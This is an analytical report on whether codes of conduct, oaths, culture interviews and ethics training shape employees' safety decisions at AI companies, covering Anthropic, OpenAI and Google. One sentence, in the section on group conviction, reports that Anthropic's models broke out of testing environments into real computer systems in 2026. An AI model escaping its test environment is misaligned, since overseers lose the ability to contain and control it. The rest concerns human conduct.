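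Only four studies used more or less objective records, such as lawsuits or share prices. In the most elaborate, Mathews (1987) compared the codes of 485 American manufacturers with the civil actions that four federal agencies had brought against them between 1973 and 1980. She found a slight effect that was not statistically significant. Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because companies often write a code when they are already in legal trouble. Companies with codes can therefore have worse records than companies without them, even if the codes work.

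Results were better at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport, where Kaptein and a colleague, Wempe, measured conditions before and after the airport introduced a code. Six months later, damage to company vehicles had fallen by 25%. Vehicle damage is a much better measure than satisfaction with a document, but the study followed one organisation without a comparison group, so a new manager or a mild winter could have produced the same fall. Kaptein was also a director at KPMG Integrity, where he had helped more than 40 companies develop codes, though he acknowledges in his review that much of the favourable evidence is weak.

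Experiments avoid the problem of who chooses to adopt a code, but their results are also mixed. Hegarty and Sims (1979) had 165 business students make a series of simulated marketing decisions about paying a kickback. Students whose letter from the company president supported ethical behaviour behaved more ethically than those whose letter did not mention ethics. In Ford and colleagues (1982), a boss asked participants to sign a report with a large error and destroy the correct figures. Some participants learned that the company's code granted amnesty to anyone who told the boss's superior the truth, but their decisions differed by only 3% from those of participants without this protection.

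Ford and colleagues concluded that codes are not really effective. Kaptein and Schwartz object that the experiment showed only that a manager has more influence than a code. Both readings matter to a developer, since a request to skip a test is most likely to come from her manager. The students in the 1979 experiment were responding to a letter from the president, and those in the 1982 experiment were responding to their boss. In both cases, a person with authority seems to have influenced them more than a document did.

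### Having a code and enforcing it

In *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño (2010) pooled the results of decades of studies of unethical decisions at work in a meta-analysis. After they accounted for other features of the workplace, having a code of conduct made no detectable difference to unethical choices, but enforcing one was associated with fewer of them.

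This fits the incentives in the earlier example, where the shortcut was worth 9 units to an engineer. A code that nobody enforces adds no penalty, so the shortcut is still worth 9. If she faces a 50% chance of a 20-unit penalty, the shortcut is worth 9 − (0.5 × 20) = −1, and she will prefer to wait.

There is less evidence on enforcement than on codes in general. *Good apples in good barrels*, a later article on codes of conduct, cautions that the meta-analytic result depends on a limited number of studies. It also argues that conscientious people respond more strongly to enforcement. If so, a version of Ladd's complaint applies to enforcement too, because penalties would most improve people who were already fairly careful.

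Kish-Gephart and her colleagues also found, to their surprise, that several of the factors they examined predicted unethical behaviour better than unethical intentions. They take this as a sign that some misconduct is more impulsive than calculated. A hypothetical scenario gives people time to weigh a choice, but an engineer who reruns a failed test until it passes may never notice that she has made one. A written code could help her only if she first recognised that she was making a choice.

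Older studies suggest that a code may even do harm if nothing else supports it. Kaptein and Schwartz cite a 1994 Ethics Resource Center survey which found that a code alone had a negative effect on how employees saw ethical behaviour at their workplace, but that the effect was positive where the company also had ethics training and an ethics office. A plausible explanation is that staff see an unsupported code as just for show, or as a way for managers to shift the blame when something goes wrong.

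In *Toward Effective Codes*, Kaptein (2011) later tried to measure what makes a code effective. He looked at a code's content, how often and how well the company communicated it, and whether senior and local managers built it into the organisation's work. Together with the existence of a code, these factors accounted for 32% of the variation in observed unethical behaviour. The existence of a code alone accounted for very little. These findings are correlational, and managers who take a code seriously probably do other things that discourage misconduct, such as hiring careful people and listening to complaints. Some of the effect attributed to the code may come from those practices.

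CIPD, a British professional body for human resources, similarly recommends concrete examples of ethical behaviour, training that continues after induction, and consistent enforcement for everyone. Consistency is hard for an AI company, which may depend on a few researchers whom its competitors would gladly hire. If the company disciplines a junior engineer for bypassing a review but overlooks the same thing in a star researcher, its staff learn that enforcement depends on rank.

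Some large companies tie pay and promotion to compliance with their code of conduct. *Codes of conduct in large companies less driven by legislation*, a report from the Rotterdam School of Management, found that more than 40% of the businesses surveyed included compliance with their code in employee assessments. At 30%, it was the deciding factor for pay and promotion. These figures come from the companies' own descriptions of their policies, which they may not enforce.

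Enforcement also depends on wording. A manager can much more easily check whether an engineer completed a required evaluation before release than whether they followed something like OpenAI's Charter. Broad principles may help people think about cases the rules don't cover, but to penalise breaches, a company has to translate those principles into acts that someone can observe.

### The Dutch banker's oath

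The best evidence that a written commitment can change real behaviour comes from Dutch banks. The Netherlands introduced an oath for senior people at financial institutions in 2013 and has required it of every employee in the sector since 2015. Employees promise, among other things, to act ethically and carefully and to put the customer's interests at the centre when balancing competing interests. They sign the oath in a ceremony arranged by their employer and can face disciplinary proceedings for breaking it.

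Weitzel and Kirchler (2022), in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, sent 51 trained auditors to 201 branches of two large banks. Each posed as a customer who wanted an €8,000 car and was considering a loan, but had €12,000 in savings and no other plans for the money. A Dutch budgeting institute advised someone in this position to keep €3,800 in reserve. Paying cash would leave €4,000, so the customer did not need a loan, but the bank would earn more by selling one. Advisers could not legally receive commission, but sales could still help them meet performance targets and advance their careers.

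Weitzel and Kirchler varied what the customer said before describing the car. In a third of the visits, the customer went straight to the request. In another third, the customer complained that their own bank cared more about profits than clients, and asked how this bank protected its customers' interests. In the rest, the customer mentioned having heard of the banker's oath and asked what it was for. Afterwards, the auditors rated how strongly the adviser had recommended the loan and the savings, each on a scale from 0 to 6.

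The advisers did not know they were in a study, and the auditors did not know its purpose. The results below are numbers of advisers, converted from percentages, with 67 advisers in each group.

| What the customer asked about first | Favoured the loan | Neutral | Favoured savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31 (46%) | 3 (4%) | 33 (49%) |
| How the bank protects customers' interests | 24 (36%) | 8 (12%) | 35 (52%) |
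| The purpose of the banker's oath | 20 (30%) | 12 (18%) | 35 (52%) |

Asking advisers about the oath cut the share who favoured the loan by 16 percentage points. If the question had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The experiment reaches the fourth rung of the ladder because it recorded what people did when good conduct went against their employer's interest.

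The result is less impressive in the right-hand column, where the number of advisers who recommended savings, the better advice, rose only from 33 to 35. Most of the change came from advisers who stopped pushing the loan and became neutral. Weitzel and Kirchler found no significant change in the average net strength of the advice. The reminder seems to have made some advisers hold back from selling the loan without making them tell the customer that she didn't need to borrow.

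Weitzel and Kirchler think the oath does more than draw attention to customers' interests, because the general question about those interests had no statistically significant effect. Their numbers are too weak to support this, since the two kinds of reminder differed by only four advisers, 24 against 20, which could easily be chance. An adviser might also have assumed that a customer who asked about the oath was unusually well informed and might complain. In that case, the advice would have changed mainly because the adviser feared a complaint, not because of what the oath says.

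The experiment could test only a reminder of the oath, not the oath itself, because the law required every adviser to swear it and there was no unsworn group for comparison. Almost half of the advisers who received no reminder still favoured a loan the customer didn't need. DutchNews' *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (2016) reported a study in which two thirds of the financial staff who had sworn the oath did not feel bound by it. The finance minister responded by threatening offenders with disciplinary proceedings, which suggests he did not expect swearing the oath to be enough.

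People who design such policies may also expect too much of them. Before the results were known, Weitzel and Kirchler asked 122 Dutch experts in regulation and policy to predict them, and paid them for accuracy. The experts' predictions implied that asking about the oath would reduce loan-pushing by 26 percentage points, from 63% to 37% of cases. A sample of 502 working people, standing in for ordinary customers, estimated the starting level more accurately and expected a fall of about 7 points. The actual fall was between the two predictions.

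An AI company could easily copy the useful part of this by having someone at a release meeting ask, just before the decision, which of the company's safety commitments applies to the model under discussion. The Dutch result is some evidence that a well-timed question can do more than a document signed years earlier. But the advisers heard the question once, from a stranger, and gave their advice minutes later, so the result is no evidence that the effect would last beyond the conversation or persist once the question became a routine agenda item.

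### The retracted study of signatures

Another study of well-timed reminders used to be popular with governments and companies, but it should no longer count as evidence. In 2012 Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top, before starting, than if they signed at the bottom. Signing first was supposed to remind people of their moral standards before they were tempted to cheat. The evidence included laboratory experiments and a field study in which a car insurer's customers reported how far they had driven.

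In 2020 the same five researchers and two colleagues published new experiments, including a much larger repeat of one of the original laboratory studies. Signing at the top did not reduce dishonesty. The following year Data Colada, a blog that checks research in behavioural science, published strong evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data. The journal then retracted the 2012 paper.

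Designers of onboarding or compliance forms therefore can't cite this work as a reason to move a signature box. The criticisms of it don't apply to the Dutch experiment, which Weitzel and Kirchler preregistered and which used different data. But the Dutch result still comes from a single study, with a p-value not far below the usual threshold, and the history of the signature result is a good reason to replicate the Dutch experiment.

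### Values on the website and values at work

Mission and value statements are usually vaguer than codes, and researchers have mostly compared them with employees' opinions or company profits. In *The Value of Corporate Culture* (2015), the economists Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales found no detectable relationship between the values that large American companies in the S&P 500 advertised on their websites and those companies' performance. Using a separate survey of employees, they found that companies performed better when staff saw their top managers as trustworthy and ethical.

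In a 2020 article for MIT Sloan Management Review, Sull, Turconi and Sull compared the values that several hundred large companies had published with what employees wrote about those companies on Glassdoor, a website for reviewing employers. Companies that officially emphasised a value, such as integrity or respect, did not on the whole get better reviews for living up to it. Reviewers are not a random sample of staff, and some write because they are angry. That would lower the scores of most companies, but it doesn't obviously explain why an official commitment to integrity did not predict which companies employees praised for it.

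Both findings suggest that an outsider learns little about a company's conduct from its published values. They do not prove that publishing values has no effect, since a company may advertise integrity because it has had trouble with it. The studies of codes and lawsuits had the same problem. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to follow companies from before they adopted a statement until some years after.

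The evidence for mission statements is slightly better. In 2011 Desmidt, Prinzie and Decramer published a meta-analysis of about twenty years of research and found a small positive relationship between mission statements and financial performance. But this may be because successful companies have more time and money to spend on writing them. Employees' opinions have a similar weakness as evidence, because people tend to think well of their managers when the company is growing and paying bonuses.

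Even a proven effect on profit would be weak evidence about safety, because accidents are too rare to show up reliably in financial results. Suppose 100 companies each face a 1% chance per year of a serious accident, and sincere safety values halve this risk in 50 of them. Over five years, we would expect 1.25 accidents among those 50 companies and 2.5 among the other 50, a difference that chance could easily hide or reverse. Most companies in both groups would have no accident, and those that spent less on precautions would report higher profits.

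Profit and caution often conflict in the decisions that matter most for safety. If a company's mission statement inspires its engineers to finish a model three months early by cutting tests short, revenue arrives sooner and the statement looks like a success. A change of wording such as OpenAI's removal of "safely" could therefore leave financial performance unchanged, or even improve it, even if it made developers less careful.

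## Anthropic: hiring and onboarding for a safety mission

Most of Anthropic's visible work on employees' values happens before they join. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. Most of the early staff came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that uses evidence to try to do the most good.

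The chief executive, Dario Amodei, told investors in November 2026 that he spends "probably 40, 50 percent" of his time on talent and culture, according to Gomez in *Anthropic CEO sells investors on safety, 'no jerks' culture*. In February he had said "a third, maybe 40%", as PureSource News relays. Both figures are his own guesses, and he gave the later one while selling shares, but no other chief executive in this report has claimed anything similar.

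### Purpose, values and control

Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's certificates of incorporation, which Zach Stein-Perlman obtained from the state of Delaware. In 2021 the company's stated purpose was to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's cultural, social and technological improvement. Every later version up to 2024 replaces that goal with "the long term benefit of humanity". Anthropic kept the word "responsibly" in every version, whereas OpenAI used "safely" in its tax returns for only two years. The comparison slightly favors Anthropic, which was never a nonprofit and so did not have to describe its mission to the IRS every year.

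Like OpenAI's for-profit arm, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. In its prospectus for selling shares to the public, it warns that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests, even in the long term. According to The Standard's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, those decisions would fall to the seven founders, who jointly direct a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and to the board. A separate body of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors.

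This gives a decision to hold back a model protection from impatient shareholders, but not from the founders. The sceptical Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that ordinary shareholders must simply trust the founders to do right by humanity. Employees, too, must largely rely on that trust.

Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, lists seven values for staff to use in everyday work. An engineer who wants more time for testing would probably find "Put the mission first" the most useful, since it makes the mission "the final arbiter in our decisions" and allows no employee to be a bystander. Another value commits the company to a "race to the top", in which developers compete to be the safest. But a colleague who wants to release the model can cite "Act for the global good", which calls for very bold action. Staff should also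 assume good intentions when they disagree. That probably makes concerns easier to raise, but it may make them harder to press once a well-meaning colleague has explained them away.

### The culture interview

Amodei told the investors that every hire goes through a culture interview and that Anthropic has turned down technically gifted candidates who did not fit. He said the company doesn't want "jerks", people who try to steal the show, or people who "aren't oriented towards the public benefit". Being easy to work with and caring about the public benefit are separate tests, since a considerate colleague may care little about catastrophic risk. Amodei did not say how many candidates failed, or which test they failed.

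Anthropic does not publish the questions. Most of what outsiders know comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an August report that relies largely on anonymous sources.

| Claim about the interview | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has held one "since day one" | Daniela Amodei, co-founder and president, in a video |
| Every hire goes through it | Dario Amodei, to investors |
| The company suggests questions but does not fully script them | One former employee, anonymously |
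| An interviewer asked how the candidate would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety and its stock fell to zero | One applicant, anonymously, and posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace site |
| Interviewers ask about a moral quandary the candidate has faced | Axios, without naming a source |
| The stock question was not always part of the interview | Two former employees, anonymously |

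The claims are compatible, since Anthropic could have held culture interviews from the start and added the question about the stock later. Posts on Blind suggest that interviewers were asking it by 2025. Some applicants remember a milder version about safety decisions that would reduce revenue. Interviewers may choose their own wording, which would explain the difference and could mean that some candidates face a harder test than others.

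The question about the stock is a vignette, so a candidate can give the noble answer without having to act on it. One writer on Blind admitted that he would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and said he would want to do good "while building a sustaining business". He thought the interviewer didn't like this. If he was right and the answer counted against him, the interview penalised candour at a company that says it values honesty. It is harder to fake an answer about a past quandary, because the interviewer can ask for details. However, some candidates may be unable to think of one, like the developers McNamara and colleagues interviewed.

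Preparation makes the interview less informative. Axios cites a Bloomberg report that some candidates pay thousands of dollars for private coaching or mock interviews with engineers from leading AI companies, and anyone has been able to read the stock question in the press since August 2026. Suppose that 60 of every 100 candidates are sincere, meaning that they would accept a large loss for the sake of safety. If interviewers pass 90% of the sincere candidates and 40% of the others, 54 sincere candidates and 16 others get through, so 77% of those who pass are sincere. If coaching raises the pass rate of the others to 70%, 28 of them get through and the sincere share drops to 66%, which is only six percentage points higher than among all candidates.

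The interview may still help by discouraging people who find the subject tiresome from applying. Anthropic encourages this self-selection by discussing its mission on its careers page. According to Axios, it also refuses to negotiate pay, which may put off candidates who care most about money, although a non-negotiable offer can still be large.

### What new employees learn

Anthropic's careers page covers hiring in some detail, from coding tools to visas, but doesn't mention onboarding or performance reviews. It also doesn't mention training on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for deciding what safeguards a more capable model needs. Anthropic may well teach all its staff about that policy, but the information-security training that outside assessors credited doesn't necessarily cover it.

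Anthropic's best-documented tool for socialising staff is a meeting called Dario Vision Quest, where Amodei addresses the whole company every two weeks, according to PureSource News. He speaks for an hour from a three- or four-page document, covering product strategy, geopolitics and the AI industry. An employee who attends every meeting hears about 26 hours of the chief executive's reasoning a year, far more than most large companies offer. She can learn how he weighs caution against competition, which she couldn't learn from a list of values.

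Zohar and Luria would still expect her own manager to matter more. Amodei's talks could also narrow the range of opinion. If he explains twice a month why Anthropic must keep up with its competitors, employees may come to treat this as a fact rather than a judgment they could dispute.

The public evidence therefore suggests that Anthropic relies mainly on selection and secondarily on socialisation. Its recruitment of Jan Leike from OpenAI in 2024 is a clear example of selection, because he had already resigned over safety and brought those values with him. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, took his move as a sign that a reputation for safety helps a company to recruit, and noted that his new job sounded almost identical to his old one.

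Anthropic could find out how much it changes people after they join by recording each candidate's interview rating and comparing it with what the person does over the next three years, such as whether she reports failed tests or asks for a delay. If people with high ratings remain more careful than people with low ones, and neither group changes, selection explains how careful they are. If the people with low ratings become as careful as the others, the cause is probably socialisation, though the company would have to check that the least careful had not left.

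Comparing different inductions would be better still, because newcomers would not choose which one they received. Researchers ran an experiment of this kind at Wipro, an Indian outsourcing company. Anthropic hires enough people to run a similar one, for example by adding a session on past disasters to the usual programme for half of one month's recruits.

### Do people stay because of the mission?

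People often cite figures from SignalFire, a venture capital firm, as evidence that Anthropic's culture works. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later. The figure was 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were also eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly eleven to one in Anthropic's favor.

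The retention figure covers very few people. Anthropic began 2023 with 85 employees and had 300 by late that year, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. If it had hired roughly 100 people by early 2023, its lead over DeepMind amounts to two employees and its lead over OpenAI to about 13, which is harder to attribute to chance.

The figures on engineers' moves may also reflect company size. If SignalFire didn't adjust for it, a large company will appear to lose people to a small one even when staff like both equally. For example, if a company with 800 engineers and one with 100 each lose 2% of them to the other, 16 people move one way and two the other, a ratio of eight to one. SignalFire's researchers acknowledged that some of the movement was to be expected, because Anthropic was the hot new startup and DeepMind had a larger team of long-serving staff, but they called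 the scale of the shift striking.

Such data usually come from public career profiles, which people update late or not at all. Two engineers who reportedly left Anthropic for Meta had not updated theirs when TechRepublic wrote about them.

Even perfect retention figures would not show why people stayed. Amodei thinks it was the mission. He said that Meta's enormous pay packages were an attempt to buy something that cannot be bought, "alignment with the mission", and that some of his staff refused even to talk to Mark Zuckerberg. Turning down such an offer is some evidence for his view. But these employees also held shares in a company whose value was rising very quickly, so staying may not have been a financial sacrifice. And everyone in the retention figures joined by early 2023, when Anthropic was small and full of people from the safety movement, so their loyalty is weak evidence about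 the thousands who joined later.

### Growth and the stock-market listing

Anthropic's prospectus says the company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by thezvi, a blogger who follows the industry. At least 5,000 of them, or 94%, must have joined after the company passed 300 staff in 2023. Press reports in August still gave a figure of around 2,500, more likely because reporters were using an old number than because the company doubled in weeks.

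Schein's argument that constantly changing membership weakens a culture applies fairly strongly here. Growth also affects the culture interview, because the interviewers are nominated employees. When Anthropic had 300 staff, most interviewers had probably joined for the same reasons as the founders. Many of today's potential interviewers are recent hires, and if the interview let through some people who care less about safety, a few of them may now be deciding which candidates pass.

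A source told Axios that Amodei himself has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. Three former employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center". Accounts from five unnamed people can't show how common this view is among 5,300 employees, and former employees may be unusually critical. The reported split between early believers and newer hires is plausible, but nobody has published a staff survey that compares the two groups.

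Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The Week's *Anthropic*, a digest of press commentary, reports that the company raised $81 billion and that nearly all of its employees are now millionaires. Fortune (2026) had written in August that the expected windfall appeared to worry the company's leaders. The founders will also become extremely rich, though they have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The pledges are not binding, as Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* notes, and each founder planned to sell about $250 million of stock in the offering.

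Since the listing, employees can put a dollar figure on the interview question. Suppose an engineer owns $2 million in shares and thinks that delaying a model would cut the share price by 10%. The delay would cost her $200,000, which is likely to be more than any bonus her manager could offer for caution. She can also check the share price on her phone all day, so she gets feedback from it as often and as quickly as from her manager. She has to weigh that feedback against a safety value she last discussed in an interview three years ago.

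Wealth could have the opposite effect once an engineer sells her shares. With $2 million in the bank, she loses nothing when the share price falls, and she can risk annoying her manager or resign. Anthropic offers to match shares that employees donate to charity, up to a quarter of their grant, which might also make their wealth depend less on the company's value. Safety may suffer most while employees' wealth is still in unsold shares.

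Employees have already lost money as the company's market value fell. It closed at about $1.76 trillion on the first day and had slipped towards $1 trillion by 28 November, according to Nolan. No safety decision caused that fall, but employees might see a future fall very differently if they could blame it on a colleague's request for more tests.

### The pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) and *The end of voluntary pauses* (Transformer, 2026), the company dropped this promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

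The change affects what staff can ask for. An engineer who thought the safeguards inadequate could once have cited an unconditional promise. Her manager can now reply that Anthropic is not far enough ahead to pause, and she has no easy way to prove him wrong. Three or four companies have taken turns at the top of most rankings in 2026, so Anthropic may seldom be far enough ahead. OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause applies in the reverse case, when a careful rival is in the lead. If the two companies are about level, Anthropic isn't far enough ahead to pause, and OpenAI can say that nobody has overtaken it.

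Anthropic has a reasonable defence. A pause by Anthropic alone might not make anyone safer if a less careful company would then take the lead, and a promise that Anthropic would not keep is worse than none. Anthropic has also been fairly open about its position. According to thezvi, the company makes clear in its prospectus that it will not slow down on its own and that slowing down has to happen across the industry.

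The rewritten policy still fits poorly with the culture interview. Six months after Anthropic gave up its promise to stop regardless of competitors, Axios reported that interviewers were asking candidates how they would feel if the company stopped and lost everything. The company could say that it wants people who would accept a decision to stop if it ever made one. A candidate who had read the policy might reasonably ask what would lead the company to do so.

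Anthropic has also described the relationship between safety and speed in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In its prospectus, it praises a "low-ego, truth-seeking" culture in which capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing". But Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) quotes a recent promise to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Staff who accept the prospectus's view may be slower to notice such a tension. The promise is more useful in training because staff can follow it when they find one.

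### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic, where he had worked over the previous three years. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

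Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier in the year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and he found its efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek article based on Wall Street Journal reporting. He concluded that no company could develop AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. In *Scoop* (2026), Axios' report on his departure, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried about what it would do later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

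He had been there for only four months, which limits what he could have seen. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still had shares in OpenAI, but with a listing approaching he was probably giving up a great deal.

Coxon therefore did something close to what the culture interview asks about. If every candidate takes the interview, he must have passed it, and when he thought that safety and his own fortune conflicted, he chose safety. That counts in favour of how Anthropic selects people. But the company lost him, as OpenAI had lost Leike, and with him someone who might have argued for caution in its pretraining team. He spent the day of the listing at a protest in front of its headquarters.

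His case offers less support for socialisation. Four months of colleagues, documents and fortnightly talks did not persuade him that Anthropic was right to continue. An earlier resignation suggests the same. A safety researcher who left in early 2026 to take up poetry wrote in his farewell letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in organisations and in society. But these are only two resignations from a staff of thousands, and people who disagree quietly don't make the news.

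Anthropic had not responded when The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* appeared. ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing* reports that a spokesperson later said the company had long been transparent about the benefits and risks of AI and was building models with strong safeguards. This didn't address Coxon's main point, which was that the safeguards were inadequate for a company under so much competitive pressure. He had not accused Anthropic of hiding the risks or of having no safeguards.

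Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a more direct answer the next day, writing publicly that Coxon was correct about what staff believe. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to".

### Group conviction

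Coxon thinks staff at the two companies fail in different ways. In a passage quoted by CTech, he wrote that many at OpenAI don't grasp what is at stake, whereas people at Anthropic understand it well but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He told Axios that there was "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help justify pushing ahead. A former employee quoted in The Week similarly said many colleagues believe they are building AI for everyone's benefit, and so think it "responsible" for Anthropic to acquire more power.

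On this view, Anthropic's success in hiring people who share its beliefs is part of the problem. It looks for people who believe that AI is dangerous and that the company's mission is to make it go well. If they also believe that AI is coming anyway and that competitors are careless, it follows that Anthropic should stay near the front, and each new fear about AI becomes another reason to hurry. Someone who doubted that Anthropic was the most careful company would be useful in such a group, but might not apply, or might do badly in the interview.

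The argument for staying in the race can fail even if Anthropic is the most careful developer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a rival leads and 10% if Anthropic does. If Anthropic competes and has an even chance of leading, the risk seems to fall to 15%. But if its presence also makes every company test less, and this adds six points to the risk whoever wins, the total is 21% and Anthropic should have stopped. If it adds only four points, the total is 19% and Anthropic was right to compete. The disagreement between Coxon and his former colleagues is largely about the size of this added risk. Employees can't observe it in their daily work, and they have good reason to hope it is small.

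Defenders of a strong mission can argue that if Anthropic had taught its staff blind loyalty, Hubinger, a senior scientist there, would not have announced that the company has no plan for the central problem. They can also point to decisions that appear to have cost money. Anthropic refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its technology and lost government contracts, and it limited access to Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity. Axios cautions that neither choice clearly reduced overall revenue, since the Claude app reached the top of the American download charts after the military dispute.

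These events show that employees speak up and that leaders sometimes give something up, but not that the two are connected. Leaders made the decisions about the military and Mythos, and no public account attributes them to an employee's objection. Anthropic also paused some evaluations in the summer of 2026, but that was after its models had broken out of testing environments and into real computer systems.

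Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* comes closer. He published it four days after Coxon resigned, and Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. But Amodei and other executives had called for a slower pace before Coxon left, so his resignation may have affected at most the timing. The commitment was also the part of the plan that Anthropic could carry out without slowing down.

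The February rewrite is the event that best fits the critics' account, because Anthropic withdrew a promise on the ground that rivals might get ahead. The business plan also fits. According to thezvi, its core is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without it. Hubinger's statement fits both accounts, since he objected openly and still works there. The Next Web sees the people involved as trapped rather than hypocritical, because they all seem to believe in the danger but don't believe they can stop alone.

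Outsiders with real authority could test Anthropic's confidence in itself. The trustees who elect most of its board include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and did not go through the culture interview. But thezvi notes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trustees, and that employees get votes for this almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. This gives more say to staff who have committed their own money to doing good, and who are probably also the most convinced that Anthropic is doing good.

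## Google's AI Principles and ethics training

Google adopted its AI Principles in 2018 after employees objected to a military contract, and then spent several years teaching the principles to its workforce. Anthropic, by contrast, relies mainly on hiring people who already share its outlook. Google had tens of thousands of staff before it had any AI principles, so it had to influence existing employees. It has also published far more about its training than Anthropic has.

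### Project Maven and the original commitments

Google supplied some of the technology for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees, some of them senior, signed an open letter against it (AI Business, 2018). Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments* later put the number above 4,000. The employees warned that the work would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent". This gave managers who didn't share the moral objection a business reason to give way, because the engineers Google wanted to hire could easily work elsewhere.

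Google reportedly agreed not to renew the contract, and on 7 June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the Principles. Business Insider's *Google just released a set of ethical principles* described them as the company's response to the conflict. The protest changed Google's conduct but probably did not limit the Pentagon's capabilities. Maven continued after Google left, and according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, it has reportedly been used in targeting in the Iran war.

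Google called the Principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". There were seven objectives: social benefit, avoiding unfair bias, safety, accountability to people, privacy, scientific excellence, and limiting harmful uses of the technology. Google also listed four kinds of AI application that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm (where there was a material risk, Google would proceed only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed it);
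- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
- surveillance tools that breach international norms;
- technologies meant for a purpose that conflicts with generally recognised principles of international law and human rights.

The ban on weapons was probably the most useful commitment for an engineer who wanted to refuse a task, because it named something Google would not build. But it may not have ruled out Maven. Software that finds vehicles in drone footage has many uses, so a manager could argue that injury was not its principal purpose. Google also said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

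Thousands of employees had made their values known before Google wrote its AI Principles. If a later survey found that staff agreed with the Principles, Google could not credit all of that agreement to training, because some of it would have existed before anyone took a course.

### The revision of February 2025

Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) still listed the four exclusions, with a note that the list "may evolve". In February 2025 Google deleted the list and replaced the seven objectives with three broad themes: bold innovation, responsible development, and collaboration. Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* says the company quietly removed the commitment on weapons and surveillance. Google still referred to international law and human rights, but as something its oversight should consider rather than as grounds for refusing work.

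Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, defended the new approach in a blog post. They argued that there is a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead its development. That is a serious argument for working with a democratic government's armed forces, but it doesn't explain why Google also had to drop its limit on surveillance.

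Before Google revised its AI Principles, an engineer asked to work on a weapon could answer that the company had ruled it out. Now she has to argue that the project's risks outweigh its benefits, and her superiors decide whether she is right. OpenAI's staff also lost a commitment they could cite when the company stopped describing its aim as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Google's revision also made part of its earlier training obsolete, because anyone who had memorised the 2018 list had learned rules that the company later withdrew.

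### Courses, quizzes and reviews

Google began with a course adapted from Santa Clara University's material on ethics in technology. Six months after the Principles appeared, more than 100 employees had tried it, according to 9to5Google. By July 2020, IANS reported, over 800 had taken the course, called Tech Ethics, and more than 2,000 had piloted another on spotting issues under the Principles. Google had also taught over 5,000 staff on its customer-facing cloud teams to ask, for example, whether an application might exclude people from education or cause psychological harm.

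Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* said that onboarding for all new technical hires included ethics training. The company had also created a six-month ethics fellowship, whose members wrote fictional scenarios about problems such as deepfakes for its ethics reviewers to consult. Volunteers called Principles Pioneers could spend up to a fifth of their working hours testing products for unfairness and other harms, if their managers agreed.

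The table gives the main figures from that update, the 2023 update and Google's 2022 blog post *An update on our work in responsible innovation*. The last column places each figure on the ladder of evidence.

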